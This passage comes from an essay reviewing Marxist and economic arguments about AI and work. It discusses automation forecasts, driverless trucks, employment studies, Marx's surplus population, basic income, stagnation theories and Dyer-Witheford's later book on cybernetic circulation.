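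Frey and Osborne admitted that this might be only a stage. The first electric street lights each had a switch, which made the lamplighter's job so easy that children could do it. Then power companies began to control the lights from substations, and hardly anyone needed a lamplighter. Frey and Osborne doubted that generative AI would reach its "substation moment" soon, mainly because they thought the models were running short of training data and might already be near their limit. They were wrong, as models have improved enormously since GPT-4, the leading one at the time, and now work for long stretches without a person prompting each step. The employment forecast might still be correct, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds.

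### The truck drivers

The forecast for driving erred in the opposite direction, overstating how easily the work could be automated. The Oxford researchers labelled taxi, bus and delivery drivers automatable, and their classifier gave heavy-truck drivers a 79 per cent probability of automation. Truck driving looked easy to automate because it requires little originality or persuasion, but none of the nine ratings measures how well a driver copes with something unexpected on the road.

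In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, projected that in one scenario for 2030, driverless vehicles could replace 4.4 million of the 6.4 million truck drivers in the United States and Europe. Non.copyriot repeats the figure without a clear date.

Six years later, Frey and Osborne found that autonomous vehicles operated mostly in harbours, mines and warehouses, where engineers can control the surroundings, though companies were testing robotaxis in cities from San Francisco to Shenzhen. They thought the main obstacle was the harm a mistake could do, since a fatal crash can't be undone the way a chatbot's invented reference can be deleted.

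In the spring of 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight on public motorways between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software kept driving. The industry was starting with a handful of trucks and would have to grow extraordinarily fast to replace 4.4 million drivers by 2030, so the Forum seems to have been wrong about the date, at least. It may still be right that drivers will be replaced, and large job losses are most likely to begin on long motorway routes like Aurora's.

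### Counting the jobs

Studies of employment since ChatGPT's release have reached different conclusions. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots at work, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent.

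In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result.

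Both findings could be true. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, and its records ended in 2024, so it was much more likely to detect cuts to existing employees' hours than a fall in the hiring of beginners.

The payroll study can't show whether AI is the reason there are fewer beginners. American employers had other reasons to hire fewer office workers after 2022. Interest rates had risen steeply, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they needed. Comparing workers within a firm removes only part of this problem, because a company with too many programmers can stop recruiting them and keep hiring sales staff.

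Neither study gives the apocalyptics much support. Total American employment kept growing over the period that the payroll records cover, as business-as-usual economists would expect. The loss of jobs in which young people used to start is harder for those economists to explain, because their argument relies on displaced workers moving into other work. The early years of a slow tsunami would probably look much like this, but so would a few years of cautious hiring. The American figures don't yet cover a recession, which might make it possible to tell the two apart.

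Unemployment figures may not distinguish between them either, since a graduate who can't get an office job but finds shifts in a warehouse counts as employed.

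## Why the book expects insecure work instead of freedom from work

That graduate may still belong to the surplus population, the workers beyond the number that employers can profitably use. In *Capital*, Marx included people for as long as they were only partly employed, so somebody can enter and leave the surplus population in a single week. He thought that the growth of capital produced the surplus, and rejected the idea that the poor were simply too numerous.

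### Marx's arithmetic

He starts with a capital of £6,000, half spent on machinery and materials and half, £3,000, on wages. As industry mechanises, the split changes to 80 per cent and 20 per cent while the capital grows to £18,000, which leaves £3,600 for wages. Capital has tripled, but the money available for wages has risen by only a fifth. Under the old split, an extra £1,200 of capital would have produced the same rise.

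If each worker costs £30 a year, 100 jobs have become 120. Suppose that 150 people now want work, because the population has grown and machines have put some craftsmen out of business. Thirty of them are surplus, even though employers employ more people than before. The number of jobs depends heavily on how fast capital grows. If capital had only doubled, to £12,000, the wage fund would have fallen to £2,400 and 20 of the original 100 workers would have lost their jobs.

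A shortage of workers can push wages up, but employers can respond by replacing workers with machines. Marx gives an example from the English countryside in the 1850s, when labourers left for the army, the railways and the mines. In Wiltshire, weekly farm wages rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers then brought in more machinery, "and in a moment the labourers were redundant again".

Competition from the unemployed also makes people with steady jobs accept longer hours and harder work, so employers need fewer people. Marx called this surplus of workers an "industrial reserve army", which employers can hire in a boom and dismiss in a slump. The part he called "stagnant" consists of people who do work, but very irregularly, for the longest hours and the lowest pay. In his day many of them did piecework at home.

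### Hired by the task

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors expect AI to enlarge this group. He told DigiLabour that employment may become more precarious and split between a highly paid technical elite and low-paid menial workers. People who lose their jobs to software compete for the work that remains, so employers can offer lower pay and shorter contracts, or pay only for each task and not for the time between tasks.

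Hiring by the task used to require many supervisors. Algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times, rates and disciplines work, removes most of that cost. According to Non.copyriot, Uber took on more than 50,000 people a month in 2014 and 2015, a number that only software could oversee. The app offers drivers trips, sets fares, tracks cars and collects passengers' ratings, and drivers whose ratings fall too low can lose access to it. A driver waiting for a fare is part of the surplus population, in Marx's sense, until the app offers a trip.

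Amazon's warehouse staff generally have a wage and set shifts, so their case is more about how intense the work is. Robots bring goods to the packing stations, which has cut order processing time by a fifth. Non.copyriot reports that this has increased the pressure on workers. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, says Amazon uses software that automatically dismisses delivery workers who miss targets such as delivery times. But Liu also notes that Amazon became America's second-largest employer while it was automating.

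These cases show software making work less secure or more intense, but they are poor evidence for the earlier step in the argument, that AI had displaced the people who took the jobs. Uber grew in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, which had put millions of people out of work for reasons unrelated to AI.

Employers may not even need to automate. Graham-Leigh, reviewing a collection of sceptical Marxist essays, reports Kim Moody's finding that manufacturers had gained more productivity by making people work harder than by replacing them with robots. She suggests that the threat of robots might raise profits more than real robots could, because workers who expect to be replaced are less likely to refuse a tracking device.

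In chapter 3 the authors take the idea of surplus population to its limit. In Marx's account, employers still need the unemployed as a reserve to hire when trade picks up. If machines with general abilities could do every job, employers would no longer need that reserve. Such machines might even replace people as customers because, as Non.copyriot explains, they could be made to work for wages and buy their own electricity and computing power. Humanity would then be "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital", a phrase Khreiche quotes from the book.

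### Basic income and who owns the machines

Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that AI plus a universal basic income would leave "an entirely disempowered proletariat" facing a capitalism with "god-like powers". If machines produced plenty and people had no wages, taxing the machines' owners could give everyone an income. But people would have no control over the machines, and they would still have to buy what they needed from the companies that owned them.

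The loss of power is easiest to see in a strike. Danaher (2015), in *Demanding a Post-Work World*, points out that when London's train drivers stop work, everybody notices, because the trains need drivers. If software drove the trains, a strike would achieve nothing. People living on a basic income could still vote, but they would have no labour to withhold if the owners campaigned to cut the payment or threatened to invest elsewhere.

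Danaher was writing about Srnicek and Williams, the left accelerationists whose *Inventing the Future* is one of the main targets of *Inhuman Power*. Their view of where capitalism is heading is nearly as bleak as Dyer-Witheford's. Carrigan (2016), in *The future of labour in digital capitalism*, lists their predictions, including more precarity, longer jobless recoveries and growing slums as machines take over low-skilled service work. They demand a package of full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the belief that work is a virtue in itself.

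Srnicek and Williams have a strong reply to the charge of disempowerment. They want a basic income that is enough to live on, goes to everyone and is paid on top of other welfare, as a step towards ending capitalism. A warehouse worker with that income could strike for months or leave a bad job and still pay the rent. Employers would have to improve the job or automate it, and Srnicek and Williams would welcome either. People would gain this power while employers still needed them, and could use it to fight over who owns the machines.

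The shorter week would directly reduce the surplus of workers. Suppose 100 people want jobs and employers need 400 days of labour a week. A five-day week gives work to 80 people and leaves 20 competing for their places, while a four-day week gives work to all 100. Marx made much the same point when he wrote that England would not have enough workers for its existing production if it cut working hours to a reasonable level.

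This answers the objection as it applies to the transition. Dyer-Witheford's criticism applies best to a basic income that arrives after automation and depends on the owners' goodwill. But the demand for full automation undermines the other demands, because each job that disappears leaves fewer people who can strike. A four-day week at the same weekly pay has a similar problem, because a day's labour costs employers 25 per cent more, which gives them the same reason to buy machines as the Wiltshire farmers had. Workers would have to win control of the machines before their bargaining power ran out. Danaher found no discussion of this problem in *Inventing the Future*.

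### Seven struggles and a different owner

The authors of *Inhuman Power* look instead to conflicts that were already going on in 2019. They call these a "heptagon of struggles", and much of that section came out of a 2018 Toronto conference on workers' resistance to platforms. Dyer-Witheford listed them for DigiLabour:

1. Warehouse staff, couriers, drivers and clickworkers resist surveillance, faster work and low pay under algorithmic management.
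2. Technology workers protest against their employers' work for the military, immigration authorities and border police.
3. Opponents of surveillance, whose movement grew after Edward Snowden's disclosures, fight facial recognition.
4. Activists challenge systems that discriminate by race or gender in hiring, policing and welfare.
5. Local movements contest AI companies' plans to control the information that "smart cities" generate.
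6. People leave social networks in disgust at propaganda and disinformation, as they did after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.
7. A broader "techlash" against the largest companies raises demands for regulation, antitrust action and other forms of ownership.

Only the first of these movements is mainly about insecure work. Dyer-Witheford concedes that none of them necessarily has capitalist AI as its central target, though he thinks job losses could intensify them all. It is hard to see what would unite them, since engineers could force their company to drop a military contract without raising couriers' pay.

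The book's long-term aim is collective ownership. According to Non.copyriot, this would mean taking AI away from the companies that own it, running it as shared infrastructure and greatly reducing working hours, though work would not disappear. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors don't think a change of owner would be enough. Non.copyriot cites Jasper Bernes's argument that technologies are parts of larger systems, so people can't simply keep the good ones and discard the bad. For instance, a delivery network built around cheap labour might be of little use to people who wanted to abolish cheap labour. Dyer-Witheford says AI might still help free people if a communist society trained it, developed it and set its limits.

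Dyer-Witheford would go further and give up on continuous economic growth. He argues that a socialism committed to growth would keep needing more AI and could end up making people obsolete too. His alternative is to level wealth across the world, use less energy and let people decide democratically what to research. He calls this degrowth programme "a personal opinion" that his co-authors had not fully endorsed, although Khreiche finds sympathy for degrowth movements in the book's conclusion.

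### Slow growth, new jobs and two readings of Marx

All this assumes that machines make workers surplus, but Benanav thinks the main cause is slow growth. As Lordan explains in *An End to Growth*, Benanav found that manufacturing output and productivity had both grown much more slowly in the big rich economies since the 1970s. The world had more factories than it could profitably use, and services did not replace manufacturing as a source of growth.

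Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of productivity, or output per worker, as The Brooklyn Rail's *The Future of Automation* (2021) explains in words. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 2 per cent, employment rises by about 3 per cent. If output growth drops to 1 per cent while productivity still grows by 2 per cent, employment falls by about 1 per cent. Machines are replacing labour no faster than before, but the economy no longer creates enough work to make up for it. Displaced workers then crowd into low-paid services.

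Benanav therefore agrees with the book that much of the workforce will be underemployed and insecure, but he does not think AI is needed to explain it. If he is right, restraining AI would not bring secure jobs back. The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer objects that capitalism has always had overcapacity, even in its boom years, so overcapacity alone can't explain the slowdown. Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, tries to combine the two accounts. Higher productivity makes goods cheaper, so firms have to sell more of them to earn the same profit, until markets fill up and growth slows. On that view, machinery helps cause the stagnation, but the process takes decades and AI has no special role in it.

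Caffentzis objects that labour-intensive work elsewhere offsets automation. He relies on Marx's theory that only human labour creates value. A highly automated firm can make large profits, but it draws them from value that workers create in other parts of the economy, so capital as a whole must keep employing people somewhere.

This is limited comfort, because the offsetting jobs may be the badly paid, insecure ones the book predicts. It also depends on some work remaining difficult for machines. The Brooklyn Rail mentions lifting and bathing sick patients, which will probably stay hard to automate for longer than answering customers' emails. And if machines could create value, as chapter 3 of *Inhuman Power* suggests, Caffentzis's reason for expecting new jobs would no longer hold.

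Marxists also disagree about what Marx expected. Liu thinks Marx considered high unemployment caused by technology unlikely under capitalism, because displaced people sell their labour cheaply and employers find uses for it. Liu relies on a passage where Marx wrote that displaced workers do find work in the long run. Moraitis relies on the later French edition of *Capital*, where Marx wrote that the conditions for reabsorbing workers become harder and harder to meet. New industries mechanise too, and booms end sooner.

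Marx's £18,000 example fits both readings, since it creates 20 new jobs but still leaves a surplus of workers if the workforce grows faster than the number of jobs. Both readings support the book's forecast of insecure work. The book's suggestion that AI may eventually cause a general crisis of employment requires a reading closer to Moraitis's.

### Labour's share of income and insecure work

In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. That is a smaller share than in the 1970s.

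Marxists would expect a fall like this, but it doesn't show that AI is replacing workers. Labour's share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing power of large firms. An AI boom could also lower the share without displacing anybody, because chipmakers' profits and the depreciation of data centres both count as income that doesn't go to employees. The figure also leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it would fall if a taxi company's employees became Uber contractors on the same money.

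The evidence from hiring fits the book better. Marx wrote that a surplus of workers can form through dismissals or, less visibly, through the "more difficult absorption" of new ones. Liu cites the job site Indeed, where advertisements for software development jobs fell by 45 per cent between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2023. But interest rates were rising in the same months, so AI may not be the reason for the fall.

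Neither figure measures insecurity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in July 2023, 4.3 per cent of American workers were in jobs they did not expect to last, compared with 3.8 per cent in 2017 and 4.9 per cent in 1995. The survey covers only people's main jobs, so it would not count the evening work of an office worker who drives for Uber. Even so, it gives little sign that American jobs in general had become more temporary by the time chatbots arrived. Nobody has yet shown that AI caused either the low labour share or a rise in insecure work.

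### The argument restated in 2025

In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Alessandra Mularoni move the argument from production to circulation, by which they mean selling, advertising, delivering and financing goods. *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2025) explains that the big technology companies mainly automate circulation. A company that sells its stock twice as fast can reinvest the money sooner, so faster circulation can raise profits much as greater production would.

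They apply the same idea to workers. Uber, food delivery and Mechanical Turk break work into "precarious, on-call fragments", which leads to what the economist Gil Felix calls a "super-circulation" of labour power. A courier, for example, may sell twenty minutes to one app and the next twenty to another, instead of selling a working week to one firm. This account describes gig work better than the 2019 argument did, because it doesn't require AI to have displaced the courier from an earlier job.

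The politics have changed too. Degrowth, which Dyer-Witheford presented as a personal view in 2019, is now part of a joint programme called "biocommunism". Computers would help plan the economy, taking account of the labour and natural resources each activity uses. Billionaires and venture capitalists would lose control of the technology companies. Sansom (2026), in *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, finds this "too neat" because the planning software could be biased in how it shares out work and resources.

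The newer book is also more doubtful about AI as a business. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni worry about chatbots inventing answers and about "model collapse", in which systems get worse because they are trained only on other systems' output. They think such problems could burst a financial bubble and possibly put some of the largest technology companies out of business. So far the models have kept improving, but investors could still lose patience if AI earned them too little.

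A crash would hurt the companies that *Inhuman Power* expected to dominate the economy, but it would not necessarily help their workers. Firms that had borrowed heavily to buy AI would cut costs, and more people would look for work paid by the task.
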